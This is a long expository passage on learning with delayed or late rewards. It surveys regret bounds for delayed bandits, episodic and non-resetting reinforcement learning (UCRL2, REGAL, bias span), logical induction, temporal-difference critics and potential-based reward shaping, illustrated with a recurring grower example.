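With 1,000 options, the delay adds only about 14 percent to the best bound, while the bound for separate copies exceeds 10,000, which is too large to guarantee anything. Each of the 21 copies has to try all 1,000 options on its own in a twenty-first of the days, whereas a single learner can pool the feedback. With full feedback, learners don't need to try options out, so using separate copies does no harm.

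*Improved Best-of-Both-Worlds Regret for Bandits with Delayed Feedback* aims for a single algorithm that does well on both random and adversarial losses without prior information about which kind will occur. For random losses, it reports a best known extra regret of K times the largest number of missing observations, which doesn't grow with T unless that number does.

A grower who compares herself with a thousand rules for choosing between A and B needs a version of the bound that covers a class of strategies. Levy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Adversarial Contextual Bandits with General Function Approximation*, gives one for the case where an adversary also chooses the delays. For a class of N strategies, the bound is of order √(KT ln N) plus √(ln N × the sum of all delays). Over 10,000 days, with each report arriving twenty days late, the learning term is about 370 and the delay term about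 1,180. Levy also treats learners that fit a model of the losses by regression instead of handling each strategy separately. For these learners, the delay term is multiplied by the square root of the longest delay, and Levy's lower bound does not establish whether that factor is necessary.

Two papers from 2026 extend these ideas to other settings. *Lipschitz Bandits with Arbitrary Feedback Delays* covers a continuum of options in which similar options have similar rewards. Its proof separates the progress the learner would have made without delay from the effect of the delay. *Prudent-Banker* shows how a learner that gets feedback in batches can simulate one that gets it late, with exactly the same regret against every rival.

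### One weight for the whole harvest

All of these methods need to know which round each reward came from. *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback* (Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) studies a learner without that information. Each action earns a random reward that arrives after a random delay, and the learner sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. It doesn't know how many rewards are in the sum or which actions earned them.

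Their solution is to switch treatments rarely. If the grower uses B for a long stretch, nearly everything she harvests after the first few weeks comes from B, and she no longer needs labels. Someone who watched the harvests without choosing the treatments could not tell which treatment produced which harvest.

In each phase, the algorithm plays every remaining option for a long stretch and averages the rewards that arrive. It drops any option whose average is more than a set tolerance below the best, then halves the tolerance for the next phase. Between phases it plays one of the surviving options for a while and discards the rewards that arrive. Without this "bridge period", leftover rewards from one phase would affect the measurements in the next, and those leftovers are not independent of which options survived. Pike-Burke and colleagues suspect that the algorithm would work in practice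 without the bridge, but their proof uses it.

If the delays have a known bound of at most √(T/K), regret is of order

√(KT log K) + K × (mean delay)

The second term is the same as for dated slips. With two treatments and 10,000 days, the condition allows delays of up to 70 days. If the learner knows only the mean delay, the second term gains a factor of log T. If it also knows the variance of the delays, it can replace that factor with an added term of K times the variance. An upper bound on the mean or variance is enough in each case. So the grower doesn't need dates on the slips if they know an upper bound on the average time crops take.

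This helps the grower in the earlier example, who needed 336 days because she credited each morning's choice with the next 21 harvests. If she instead uses A for 28 days and then B for 28 days, and ignores the first 20 harvests of each stretch, she has eight harvests from each treatment that the other didn't affect. With σ = 2 kilos, the standard error of the difference between their averages is 1 kilo after 56 days.

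This works only because the two distributions stay the same from one stretch to the next. If the weather changed on day 29, she would attribute its effect to B. The harvest totals also have to come in often enough for her to see long runs of one treatment. A learner that sees only a single total for a long series of different choices can have exponentially larger losses.

### Whole episodes reported late

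In reinforcement learning, unlike in a bandit problem, an agent's actions can affect the situations it faces later. Howson, Pike-Burke and Filippi (2023), in *Optimism and Delays in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, study how much delayed feedback harms learning in this setting when the agent's interaction is divided into episodes. For example, a clinic that starts a patient on a treatment protocol has to treat others before the patient returns and it finds out how the treatment went.

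Each episode has H steps, and the environment has S states and A actions. The agent picks a strategy for each episode and receives the record of states, actions and rewards a random number of episodes later. Joulani and colleagues' method of sorting unused results into piles doesn't carry over, because it requires knowing which states the agent visited, and that information is late too. Running separate copies of the learning algorithm would work, but it would multiply the regret.

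One of the two methods that Howson and colleagues propose, active updating, recomputes the strategy whenever new records arrive. The other, lazy updating, waits until the number of observed visits to some combination of state, action and step has grown by a fixed proportion, for instance doubled. Waiting makes the cost of delay easy to count. Since each update needs so many new observations, the number of updates is only about HSA, up to a logarithm. At each update, about as many episodes are still unreported as the mean delay, and each of them can cost at most H. Multiplying these gives an added regret of order

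H²SA × (mean delay)

for delays that are independent draws with a finite mean. This term doesn't grow with the number of episodes.

The added term can still be large. In one of the experiments, a chain of 30 states, the agent has two actions and 30 steps per episode, and records arrive 100 episodes late on average. Ignoring constants, the added term is 5.4 million. The agent can earn at most 1 per episode, because the only reward is at the far end of the chain and the agent can get there no earlier than the last step, so it would need at least 5.4 million episodes to earn that much. The best algorithm's ordinary regret bound would take about 18 million episodes to grow as large as the added term, so the fact that the term is bounded matters only in the very long run.

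In the experiments, the agent had to keep moving right along the chain to reach the reward, with a small chance of slipping back at each step, so undirected exploration would need at least 2³⁰ episodes. Regret rose in proportion to the mean delay, as the theory predicts. Active updating did best even though its bounds are generally worse, and lazy updating came close when it updated often. Both beat an earlier method that required knowing the longest delay in advance.

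If only the rewards are late and the agent sees its states immediately, the added term should fall to HSA times the mean delay, because rewards are easier to learn than how one state leads to another. On the chain, this term is 180,000, the most the agent could earn in 180,000 episodes. Howson and colleagues prove the smaller term for one algorithm, UCRL2, and expect it to hold for the others.

### Acting on an old view of the state

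In that work the learner gets its records late, but its chosen strategy can still use the current state. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Impaired Observability* (Chen, Meng and colleagues, 2023) removes this advantage. The agent has to act on the last state it received and its memory of the actions it has taken since. A grower in this position would choose today's treatment using last week's soil test.

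One could treat the old state plus the list of later actions as a new, larger state. With 30 states, two actions and a delay of ten steps, that makes 30 × 2¹⁰ or about 31,000 combinations, and each further step of delay doubles the number. A standard algorithm would have to learn about each combination separately. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using the fact that all the combinations follow the same one-step rules. An agent that knows how each action changes the soil can work forward from last week's test. Over K episodes, their regret bound is of order

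m^(5/2) × √(H³SAK)

up to logarithms, where m is the smaller of H and one plus the longest delay. The delay enters as a power instead of an exponential. The observations have to arrive in order, and the agent gets any that are still missing at the end of the episode.

This bound compares the learner with the best strategy that also acts on late observations. The grower with week-old soil tests learns to do nearly as well as the best possible grower with week-old soil tests, who may do much worse than one who can see today's soil. Chen and colleagues examine that loss separately, and give an example in which a short delay doesn't lower the best strategy's value but a slightly longer one lowers it substantially. Learning can't recover this loss, which isn't included in regret.

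### Waits that keep growing

In the results above, the outstanding reports become a small share of the total if the agent runs long enough. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor (2016), in *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays*, study a learner for which this never happens. It tries to predict the results of computations that are too large to run, after seeing the results of smaller ones. As the computations get harder, their results take longer and longer to arrive.

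They show with a series of coin tosses that no learner can then guarantee an average regret that goes to zero. A forecaster has to predict the first coin once, the second ten times, the third a hundred times and so on, and it finds out how each coin landed only after its last forecast for that coin. The coins are fair, so the best forecast is always 50 percent, which has a squared error of 1/4. After four coins and 1,111 forecasts, a forecaster that always says 50 percent has lost about 278. Its regret is measured against two other forecasters, one that always predicts heads with certainty and one that always predicts tails. One of these was right about the fourth coin all 1,000 times, so it has lost at most 111. The first forecaster's regret is therefore at least 167, or 15 percent of the number of forecasts. The same happens after every later coin, though which of the other two is ahead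 may change.

No forecaster can avoid this without correctly guessing the coin flips. At the end of each series, nine tenths of all the answers have only just come in, and the gambler who was lucky last time appears highly skilled. Giving less weight to later forecasts would even out the luck in these flips, but any particular choice of weights would fail on a series that grows fast enough.

Garrabrant and colleagues therefore do not try to bound regret over all forecasts. Their algorithm compares two forecasters only on a sparse set of occasions, chosen so that the answer to each question is known before the next one comes up, so one lucky guess can't count a thousand times. If the collection contains a forecaster that is optimal on some subsequence, the algorithm's predictions on that subsequence eventually become as good. This can take a very long time. Ten independent tests on the coins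 require about 1.1 billion forecasts, and they describe their own bounds as weak. The guarantee also doesn't apply if the best available forecaster is good but not optimal.

### Unbiasedness from feedback

Later that year, Garrabrant and others used the same idea in *Logical Induction* (2016), a theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or refuted them. Each day, a logical inductor sets a price between 0 and 1 for a share in each statement, while a slow process works through the proofs. A share pays 1 if its statement is true. By definition, no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits from these prices while risking only a limited amount.

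The "unbiasedness from feedback" theorem gives the following conditions under which the forecasts of a computable logical inductor over a consistent theory are right on average.

- A program can write down the questions φ₁, φ₂, … efficiently (the nth in time polynomial in n), and the theory can prove or refute each of them.
- Weights w₁, w₂, … between 0 and 1 pick out the forecasts to be checked. They add up to infinity. They may depend on the inductor's own prices, but only through continuous functions of the prices so far that a program can generate efficiently.
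- There is a strictly increasing function f with f(n) > n, which a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n), and every weight is zero except on days f(1), f(2), f(3) and so on.
- A program can determine whether the question of day f(n) is true in time of order f(n + 1), the number of the next permitted day.

If P_i(φ_i) is the price of question i on day i, and v_i is 1 if the question is true and 0 if it is false, then

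Σ w_i (P_i(φ_i) − v_i) / Σ w_i → 0

where both sums run over the first n days, as n grows. The weighted average of the forecasts approaches the weighted frequency of truth.

The grower's delay is fixed, so the days of each of her 21 notebooks form a sequence in which each answer arrives before the next question. Together these sequences cover her whole life, so a forecaster that is unbiased on each of them is unbiased overall. With the coins, no finite number of such sequences covers all the forecasts, because the hundred forecasts about the third coin need a hundred sequences, the next thousand need a thousand, and so on.

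Without the condition on feedback, *Logical Induction* proves only that the average error comes arbitrarily close to zero again and again. Between those times the average may vary widely, as it does for a sensible forecaster who gives each coin flip a 50 percent chance of heads.

Some kinds of learning are still possible when answers arrive late. If a program can efficiently generate a sequence of provable statements, the inductor's price for the nth statement on day n tends to 1, even if the proofs take much longer to find. Otherwise a trader could buy a share whenever the price was too low, wait for the proof, collect the profit and buy again. The wait doesn't matter, because the trader can repeat this forever. The theorem doesn't limit how long the prices take to approach 1.

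### What a late reward may depend on

All of these guarantees allow rewards to arrive late, but none lets an action leave behind a state that changes what later choices (or, in the episodic results, later episodes) can earn. In Joulani and colleagues' model, the reward for a given day depends only on that day's action and on what the environment did that day. Pike-Burke and colleagues draw the reward from a distribution that depends only on the action. In the episodic results, actions change the state only until the episode ends, so a whole episode takes the place of a single action. When the task is to forecast whether mathematical statements are true, the forecasts have no effect on the answers.

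The slow soil breaks this rule only mildly, because the 3 kilos that B adds arrive whichever treatment the grower is using by then. She could therefore count them as a late, unlabelled part of B's reward, and she could detect them by using each treatment for a long stretch. If the residue helped only crops treated with A, the 3 kilos would depend on two choices made twenty days apart, and she couldn't credit them to either one alone.

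The notebooks fail even in the mild case. When she uses B on day 12, she enters 4 kilos in notebook 12, which she won't open again until day 33. The extra 3 kilos arrive on day 32, so she enters them in notebook 11, under whatever treatment she chose using that notebook.

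## The view that an environment which recurs is enough

The notebooks fail on the slow soil because the grower records her treatments and yields but not the condition of the field. If she also tests the soil every morning, she can learn what each treatment does to it overnight and work out how the treatment will affect later harvests. Several guarantees use this idea to allow actions to affect later rewards without requiring resets. They assume instead that the agent can always get back to a good situation, and the regret depends on how long that takes.

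### States, and the time it takes to reach them

Most of these guarantees concern a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has S states, and the agent always sees which one it is in and chooses among A actions. The current state and action determine the probabilities of the reward, which lies between 0 and 1, and of the next state. Earlier events don't change these probabilities, so an action can affect later rewards only through the state it leads to.

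The slow soil is an MDP if the state records on which of the last twenty days the grower used B. This gives 2²⁰ states, or about a million. A soil test with ten grades would give ten states, but she could use the grade as the state only if it captured everything about the soil that matters for the future.

*Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* (Jaksch, Ortner and Auer, 2010) defines regret as T times the highest possible long-run average reward, minus the reward the learner earned. This is a form of policy regret, so it includes the 2 kilos a day that a grower on the slow soil gives up by always using A.

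Two measures describe how quickly an agent in an MDP can escape the effects of its past. The mixing time of a strategy is the number of steps after which the probability of being in each state is close to its long-run value, wherever the agent started. The diameter D is a property of the environment rather than of a strategy. It is the average number of steps the fastest strategy needs to get from one state to another, for the pair of states where that average is largest. On the slow soil D is only 20, because the grower can produce any list of twenty treatments by applying them in order.

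A finite diameter is a weaker assumption than ergodicity, which in the strict sense means that every strategy eventually visits every state. The farm isn't ergodic, since a grower who only uses A never sees enriched soil, but its diameter is finite because any state can be reached from any other by some strategy. If the environment contains a trap, the diameter is infinite.

### How UCRL2 learns

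Jaksch and colleagues' algorithm, UCRL2, works in phases. (They call the phases episodes, though nothing resets between them.) Each phase has four steps.

1. The agent goes through its records. For each state and action, it computes the average reward so far and how often each next state followed.
2. It forms a confidence set, which contains every MDP that is compatible with those records. If it has tried an action N times in a state by step t, the true average reward must lie within √(7 ln(2SAt/δ) / 2N) of the observed one. The true probabilities of the next states may differ from the observed frequencies by at most √(14 S ln(2At/δ) / N), summed over all next states. Here δ is the probability with which the final guarantee may fail.
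3. It plans optimistically. Among all the MDPs in the set, it looks for the one whose best strategy earns the most, and adopts that strategy. It computes the value of each state with one step left, then two, and so on. At every stage, it shifts as much probability as the set allows from the worst next states to the best one.
4. It follows the strategy until it has taken some action in some state as often during this phase as in all earlier phases together. Then it starts a new phase.

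The confidence sets are wide at first. Suppose there are ten states and two actions, δ = 0.05, and the grower has farmed for 10,000 days. If she has tried a treatment fewer than 476 times on some grade of soil, she still can't rule out any possibility for where it leads.

Optimism makes the agent explore. If the optimistic model is accurate, the agent earns about as much as it would with the best strategy. Otherwise, the agent collects data that contradict the model and shrink the set of plausible models. The doubling rule limits how often the agent changes strategy. With ten states and two actions, it starts at most 392 phases in two million steps. Each change can lose the agent up to D in reward, because it may abandon a route shortly before reaching the reward.

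The size of the regret follows from how wrong the hopeful model can be. An error in the transition probabilities costs at most the size of the error times the difference in value between the best and worst states. That difference is at most D, since an agent in the worst state could travel to the best one in D steps on average and would miss at most D in reward on the way. After N trials of an action, the error is of order √(S/N). Summed over T steps and SA combinations of state and action, these errors come to about √S × √(SAT). Multiplying by D gives DS√(AT). The exact theorem is that, with probability at least 1 − δ, regret is at most

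34 · D · S · √(A T ln(T/δ))

Jaksch and colleagues also prove that, with at least ten states and ten actions and a large enough D and T, every algorithm has an MDP on which its expected regret is at least 0.015√(DSAT). Their example has pairs of states, one with no reward and one with a reward of 1 per step. Every action moves the agent between the two states of a pair with the same small probability, except for one action in one pair, which is slightly more likely to reach the rewarding state. The learner has to find that action among about SA/4 candidates, and testing each one takes a long time because the agent rarely moves between states. The upper and lower bounds both grow with √T, but they differ by a factor of √(DS), apart from constants and logarithms.

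### How long the grower would have to live

With D = 100 days, S = 10 grades of soil and A = 2 treatments, UCRL2's bound is about 1,414√T, leaving out its constant and logarithm. This exceeds T, and so guarantees nothing, until T passes 2 million, which takes about 5,500 years at one choice a day. With the constant, the logarithm and δ = 0.05 included, it takes about 64 billion steps, or 175 million years. UCRL2 may learn much faster on a particular farm, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

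Later work narrowed the gap to the lower bound, mainly through tighter confidence sets. Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020), in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*, use sets that shrink faster when outcomes vary little. Their bound is of order √(DΓSAT), where Γ is the largest number of states that can follow any one action. Tossou, Basu and Dimitrakakis (2019), in *Near-optimal Optimistic Reinforcement Learning using Empirical Bernstein Inequalities*, report a bound of √(DSAT) up to logarithms, the same order as the lower bound. If constants and logarithms are ignored, the bounds start to guarantee something after the following times.

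| Bound | Steps | At one choice a day |
|---|---|---|
| Jaksch and colleagues: DS√(AT) | 2,000,000 | 5,500 years |
| Fruit and colleagues, with Γ = 2: √(DΓSAT) | 4,000 | 11 years |
| Tossou and colleagues: √(DSAT) | 2,000 | 5.5 years |

The constants can matter more than the growth rate. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* (2019) also proves a bound of order √(DSAT), but the proof holds only once T passes a threshold, which for this farm is more than 10⁷⁴ steps. The algorithm in *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020) cuts the initial period in which the theorem gives no useful guarantee to about a tenth of UCRL2's. It also introduces a local diameter, which can vary by state.

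A short recovery time isn't enough if there are many states. The slow soil has a diameter of 20, but with a million states even a bound of √(DSAT) guarantees nothing for the first 42 million steps, or 115,000 years. A grower who could not group the soil's states into a few grades would get no useful guarantee from any of these theorems.

### Counting only the way to good reward

The diameter includes the time to reach states nobody wants to reach. Suppose the grower has a wet field that yields 0.95 a day, on a scale where a drained field yields 1. On each day that she digs, she has a 1 percent chance of finishing the drains, and once drained the field never gets wet again. The diameter is infinite because she can't go back to the wet field, but that does her no harm.

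Bartlett and Tewari (2012), in *REGAL*, replace the diameter with a measure that does not depend on such journeys. A state's bias is the long-run advantage or disadvantage, in total reward, of starting there and following the best strategy. The bias span is the difference between the highest and lowest bias. Digging takes 100 days on average, and she loses 0.05 a day to the wet field in the meantime, so the span is 5.

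They also define a one-way diameter, the longest expected time to get from any state to the best one by the fastest route. Here it is 100. They prove that the span is at most the one-way diameter, which is at most D. From a worse state, the agent can always go to the best state and then act as it would have from there, so it loses at most the reward it misses on the way. That loss is small if the rewards on the way are nearly as good.

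Their algorithm modifies UCRL2. The learner starts with an upper bound H on the true span and, when planning, ignores every model whose span exceeds H. Regret is then of order HS√(AT). If the grower's ten-grade farm had H = 5, the bound would take effect after about 5,000 steps, even with an infinite diameter. The constrained planning step is hard to compute. *Efficient Bias-Span-Constrained Exploration-Exploitation in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) relaxes it into a problem that a form of value iteration can solve. Its algorithm, SCAL, has the same guarantee. *Regret Minimization for Reinforcement Learning by Evaluating the Optimal Bias Function* improves the order to √(HSAT), again with a known H.

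The learner needs H to limit how much value it can assign to states it has never seen. UCRL2 assumes that such a state gives the maximum reward and that every action has a small chance of leading there. If the state is unreachable, the agent may keep trying to reach it and never settle on the best available strategy.

*Near Optimal Exploration-Exploitation in Non-Communicating Markov Decision Processes* (2018) proves that regret can grow faster when a learner isn't given H. In its example, one action has a probability ε of leading to the best reward, which is 1 per step. If ε is above zero, the agent should keep taking that action, and both the diameter and the span are 1/ε. If ε is zero, the action is useless, and the best available average and the span are both 1/2. No finite number of failures can distinguish an ε of zero from a very small one. A learner that is efficient for every positive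 ε therefore has to keep testing the action occasionally, so its regret can't stay logarithmic in T when ε is zero. When the diameter was infinite, regret grew logarithmically for SCAL, which is given a bound on the span, and like √T for TUCRL, which isn't. The difference is moderate, because TUCRL's average shortfall still went to zero.

### How soon a strategy shows what it earns

Eight years before the UCRL2 paper, Kearns and Singh (2002) considered what could reasonably be expected of an agent without resets in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*. Some strategies earn a lot eventually but take a long time to do so, while others earn less but sooner, so which is better depends on how much time the agent has. Kearns and Singh therefore require the learner to compete with a strategy only after enough time for that strategy's average reward to get close to its long-run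 level.

Kearns and Singh measure this time by the ε-return mixing time. It is the smallest T such that, over T steps or any longer period, the strategy's expected average reward is within ε of its long-run average from every starting state. Suppose one state gives no reward and leads, with probability 1 percent per step, to a state that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. The agent misses about 100 in reward before it reaches the second state, so its average over T steps falls short by about 100/T. The return mixing time is therefore 1,000 steps for ε = 0.1 and 10,000 for ε = 0.01. Kearns and Singh's algorithm achieves an average reward within ε of that of the best strategy whose return mixing time is at most T. The number of steps it needs is polynomial in T, 1/ε and the number of states.

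This result is for average reward, where what they call "youthful mistakes" matter little in the long run. Under discounting, the algorithm is guaranteed only to end in some state with a strategy that is nearly optimal from that point on.

Dong, Van Roy and Zhou (2021), in *Simple Agent, Complex Environment*, remove ε from the definition. The reward averaging time of a strategy is the smallest τ such that, for every history h and every length T,

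|average reward over T steps from h − long-run average| ≤ τ/T

In the last example τ is 100. For the best strategy, the reward averaging time is essentially the same thing as the bias span.

The trials on the slow soil had this form. B's average over L days was 60/L kilos below its long-run average, and A's was 60/L kilos above its own, so both have an averaging time of 60 when rewards are measured in kilos. B's long-run average is 2 kilos higher than A's, so B came out ahead only when the two errors together, 2 × 60/L, were smaller than 2 kilos, which requires a trial of more than 60 days.

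Recovery time is a weaker form of fast feedback. With fast feedback, the agent soon learns what a single action earned. In an environment that recurs, the agent may never learn what the treatment on day 12 was worth, but it can learn what a whole strategy earns on average by following that strategy for several times its averaging time.

UCRL2 does better than comparing whole strategies because it receives another kind of prompt feedback, the next state, one step after each action. It can therefore learn to predict the transitions and compute the late effects by planning. This uses both aids that Demski named in *The Credit Assignment Problem*, an assumption about the environment and a learned model. UCRL2 must also observe the state, which Kearns and Singh concede may be impractical in some problems.

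### An agent that can't see the whole state

Dong and colleagues drop the requirement that the agent sees the state. Their agent keeps a summary of its history, which it updates by a fixed rule after each observation, and S now counts the possible summaries. For each summary and action, it keeps an estimate of future discounted reward, plus a bonus that shrinks as it gains experience. It takes the action with the highest estimate. Against strategies with averaging time at most τ, its regret is at most of order

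(√(SA) + τ)T^(4/5) + SA·T^(1/5) + τ⁵ + ΔT

up to logarithms. The number of states in the environment doesn't appear. The distortion Δ measures how much the best achievable future reward can differ between histories that give the same summary.

The agent's discount factor rises over time, so it looks further ahead as its data accumulate. With policy gradient, the fixed discount was either a preference or a guess that the agent never corrected. Here it is a guess that the agent relaxes, but very slowly, because the planning horizon grows only like t^(1/5). On the slow soil, an agent needs a horizon of about 19 days before giving up 1 kilo now for 3 kilos in twenty days looks worthwhile. If the horizon were exactly t^(1/5), the grower would reach that point after about 2.3 million days. With τ = 100, S = 10, A = 2 and no distortion, the bound as a whole guarantees nothing for about 45 billion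 steps.

In one simulation, Dong and colleagues' agent runs a service station where each customer pays $1 on arrival. Fast service costs $0.50 per step and always finishes within the step. Slow service is free but has a 50 percent chance of finishing at each step. The number of new customers depends on the longest service time among the last twelve customers, so long service times reduce later business. The best strategy is to serve everyone fast, which earns $0.50 per step.

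Two simpler agents, both starting with slow service, serve as comparisons for the optimistic agent. One estimates how often customers arrive and assumes that its own service doesn't affect this rate. The other occasionally tries fast service to see whether that raises its average reward, much as policy gradient methods do. Neither ever gives up slow service. A few fast services hardly change the longest of twelve waits, so occasional trials bring no benefit. On average over 200 simulations, the optimistic agent eventually learned that its service affected later arrivals, and it improved its earnings.

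The agent's summary records only whether a customer is present, not the station's reputation. The theorem's distortion term is therefore unlikely to be zero here, but the agent learned anyway. The slow soil example shows how pessimistic that term can make the bound. If the grower's summary leaves out the soil, two histories with the same summary can differ by 60 kilos in future harvests, which is 7.5 on a scale where the largest daily yield counts as 1. The bound then allows a regret of more than 7T and so guarantees nothing. Yet the grower's best strategy is to choose B every day, which requires no knowledge of the soil.

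### Counting unknowns instead of states

In *Dimensional regret without resets*, the AI alignment researcher Vanessa Kosoy deals with the number of states in another way. The grower may know a good deal about how soil works. If she lacks only two numbers, such as how much B adds and how strongly the effect varies, she doesn't have to learn about each of a million states separately.

Kosoy's learner starts with a prior, a probability for each hypothesis about how the environment works. It draws one hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and follows the best strategy under that hypothesis for a fixed period. Then it updates the probabilities and draws again. This method, posterior sampling, explores because it sometimes draws an unlikely hypothesis. Kosoy bounds the Bayesian regret, the average regret over the prior, in the limit as the agent's discount factor approaches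 1.

The bound depends on the largest bias span of any hypothesis and on three kinds of dimension, instead of on the numbers of states and actions:

- The Russo–Van Roy–Osband dimension measures how long a series of situations can be if hypotheses that nearly agree on the earlier ones can still differ noticeably on each new one.
- The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension measures how fast the number of distinguishable hypotheses grows as one distinguishes them more finely. For a smooth family with two unknown numbers, it is at most 2, however many states there are.
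- The local dimension counts the independent ways in which hypotheses can differ about a single step.

These numbers can also be large. In Kosoy's example of a grid of cells that all change at once, the local dimension grows exponentially. In a later addition to the essay, she gets a useful bound for this example by splitting each step into smaller ones in which the cells change one at a time.

The theorem rules out traps with a strong condition, under which the agent cannot lose any long-run value, even through bad luck. In earlier work, Kosoy required only that the agent not lose it on average, and she would like to get back to that weaker condition. Her bound doesn't worsen as the number of states grows, but like the others, it depends on the environment being forgiving.

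### The dispute over real recovery times

Demski objects to policy gradient on the grounds that the universe would end before real life returned to its earlier situations. He considers this true "basically by definition", presumably because the universe finishes mixing only when it settles into heat death. The objection applies to these guarantees too, since a guarantee would be worthless if the agent had to wait for the whole world to mix.

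One reply is that Kearns and Singh's definition requires only the average reward to settle. They note that a strategy may quickly reach a set of states that all give the same reward, then take a very long time to spread out among them. Such a strategy has a long ordinary mixing time but a short return mixing time. The stones in the grower's field may never be arranged the same way twice, but the yield under B still settles within weeks. Bartlett and Tewari's span goes further, since it leaves out every journey that the agent has no reason to make. The drained field never returns to its old state, but this doesn't weaken the guarantee.

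That answers Demski's objection as worded, but good reward can itself be slow to reach. Suppose the grower could plant an orchard that bears no fruit for 4,000 days and then yields more reward than any treatment. Kearns and Singh's approach doesn't count it against her if she misses the orchard within a shorter time. Dong and colleagues find that after T steps their agent can compete with strategies whose averaging time is a small fraction of T^(1/5). To compete with a strategy whose averaging time is 4,000 days, the agent would need more than 10¹⁸ days. An agent in this position keeps its guarantee only because it isn't compared with the strategies that take longest to produce reward.

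The environment may also change before the agent has learned it. Jaksch and colleagues allow this if the number of changes is limited and the diameter never exceeds D. They restart UCRL2 at growing intervals, and their regret bound for ℓ different versions of the environment is of order ℓ^(1/3) T^(2/3) DS√A. If the grower's farm went through ten climates, the bound would guarantee nothing for about 28 billion days, even ignoring its constant factor. Jaksch and colleagues also cite a result that regret can grow in proportion to T if an opponent sets the rewards in response to the learner's history.

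Kumar, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that vanishing regret is the right goal for a long-lived agent. An agent with limited computing power can use only a limited amount of information, so they expect its regret per step to persist. For such an agent, an event that recurs only rarely, such as a drought once in sixty years, may not be worth remembering.

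How long recovery takes in practice is an empirical question, but neither side offers measurements. Demski gives no figures for real mixing times, and the theorems treat D, H or τ as given. Dong and colleagues designed their simulated station so that twelve quick services are enough to restore a bad reputation.

An agent could measure recovery time by returning to a familiar strategy after each experiment and noting how long its average reward takes to return to the old level, but it would learn only about the states it has already visited. If the grower's field has recovered within twenty days from every treatment so far, she still doesn't know how long it would take to recover from an untried treatment, or whether it would recover at all.

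## The view that a learned prediction can replace late reward

UCRL2 learns how each treatment changes the soil, then plans ahead to work out how much reward the change will bring. A learner can also skip the planning and directly learn one number for each situation, the reward to expect from then on. If these numbers are accurate, the grower can judge her day 12 treatment on the morning of day 13.

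### Credit on day 12

A value function V gives the expected future reward from each state s under a given strategy. With discounting,

V(s) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …]

where r₁ is the reward of the coming step, r₂ that of the step after it, and so on. Everything after r₁ belongs to the value of the next state s′, so an accurate V satisfies V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)], the Bellman equation. On any particular day the two sides may differ, and the difference is the temporal-difference error:

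δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The error is the day's harvest plus the forecast for tomorrow onwards, minus what the grower expected that morning. If V is accurate, the average error after an action is how much better that action is than the strategy's usual choice. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) describes values as turning a signal that depends on the future into one that depends only on the present.

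Suppose the grower on the slow soil normally uses A, which yields 5 kilos a day. She discounts at γ = 0.99, so her forecast on plain soil is 5/(1 − 0.99) = 500 kilos. She already knows that B adds 3 kilos to the harvest twenty days later, and she uses it once, on day 12.

| Day | Treatment | Forecast that morning | Harvest | Error δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | B | 500.00 | 4 | +1.45 |
| 13 | A | 502.48 | 5 | 0 |
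| 31 | A | 502.97 | 5 | 0 |
| 32 | A | 503.00 | 8 | 0 |
| 33 | A | 500.00 | 5 | 0 |

The error of 1.45 is the value of the 3 later kilos, which are worth 2.45 when they are twenty days away, minus the kilo she lost by not using A. B gets the full 1.45 on the day she used it. The 8 kilos on day 32 cause no error because she has expected them since day 13.

This works only if her forecast changes with the soil. If she forecast 500 every morning, the error would be −1 on day 12 and +3 on day 32, and she would again credit A with what B had added.

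### Actor and critic

Actor-critic methods use this error to update both a forecast and a strategy. The critic is the learned forecast, and after each step the method adds a fraction α of the error to V(s). The actor is the strategy, and the method makes the action just taken more likely if the error was positive and less likely if it was negative. The method needs no episodes. *The Credit Assignment Problem* points out that, although researchers call the method model-free, the critic is still a model of sorts because it predicts reward, if not soil or weather.

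An accurate critic would also remove most of the noise of plain policy gradient. Each choice gets a single error with the noise of one harvest instead of 21, so the grower would need 16 days instead of 336. An inaccurate critic reduces the noise just as much but gives her the wrong numbers.

The critic can also become inaccurate because the actor has changed. Suppose B's residue helps only crops treated with A. Using B once still produces an error of +1.45, because the forecast assumes that she will go on using A, so the actor shifts towards B. If she ends up using B every day, the residue is wasted and she harvests 4 kilos a day instead of 5. The critic then has to learn the value of the new strategy from new harvests before it can guide her back towards A.

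### Paying early and taking it back

Designers often try to speed up learning by adding rewards of their own, a practice called reward shaping. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, include an example of how this can go wrong. A cyclist loses 1 per step and earns 100 on reaching a goal, and the designer adds 3 for each step towards the goal. A step forward and a step back now earn 1 together, so the cyclist earns the most by never reaching the goal. Randløv and Alstrøm had this problem in 1998 when they rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal without punishing it for riding away, and it rode in circles around the starting point.

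Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of extra reward that avoids this. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s) for each state and adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to each step's reward. Over n steps, the discounted extras are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + … + [γⁿΦ(sₙ) − γⁿ⁻¹Φ(sₙ₋₁)]

Each positive term cancels the negative term in the next bracket, which leaves γⁿΦ(sₙ) − Φ(s₀). If γ is below 1 and Φ is bounded, the first term goes to zero as n grows. Every strategy's total therefore changes by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the best strategy stays the same. The cyclist now loses 3 for each step back, so riding back and forth gains nothing. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any extra reward without this form changes the best strategy in some environment.

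The same cancellation happens in an undiscounted life of T steps, where the extras add up to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). Regret computed from the shaped rewards then differs from real regret by at most the gap between the highest and lowest potential, no matter how long the life is.

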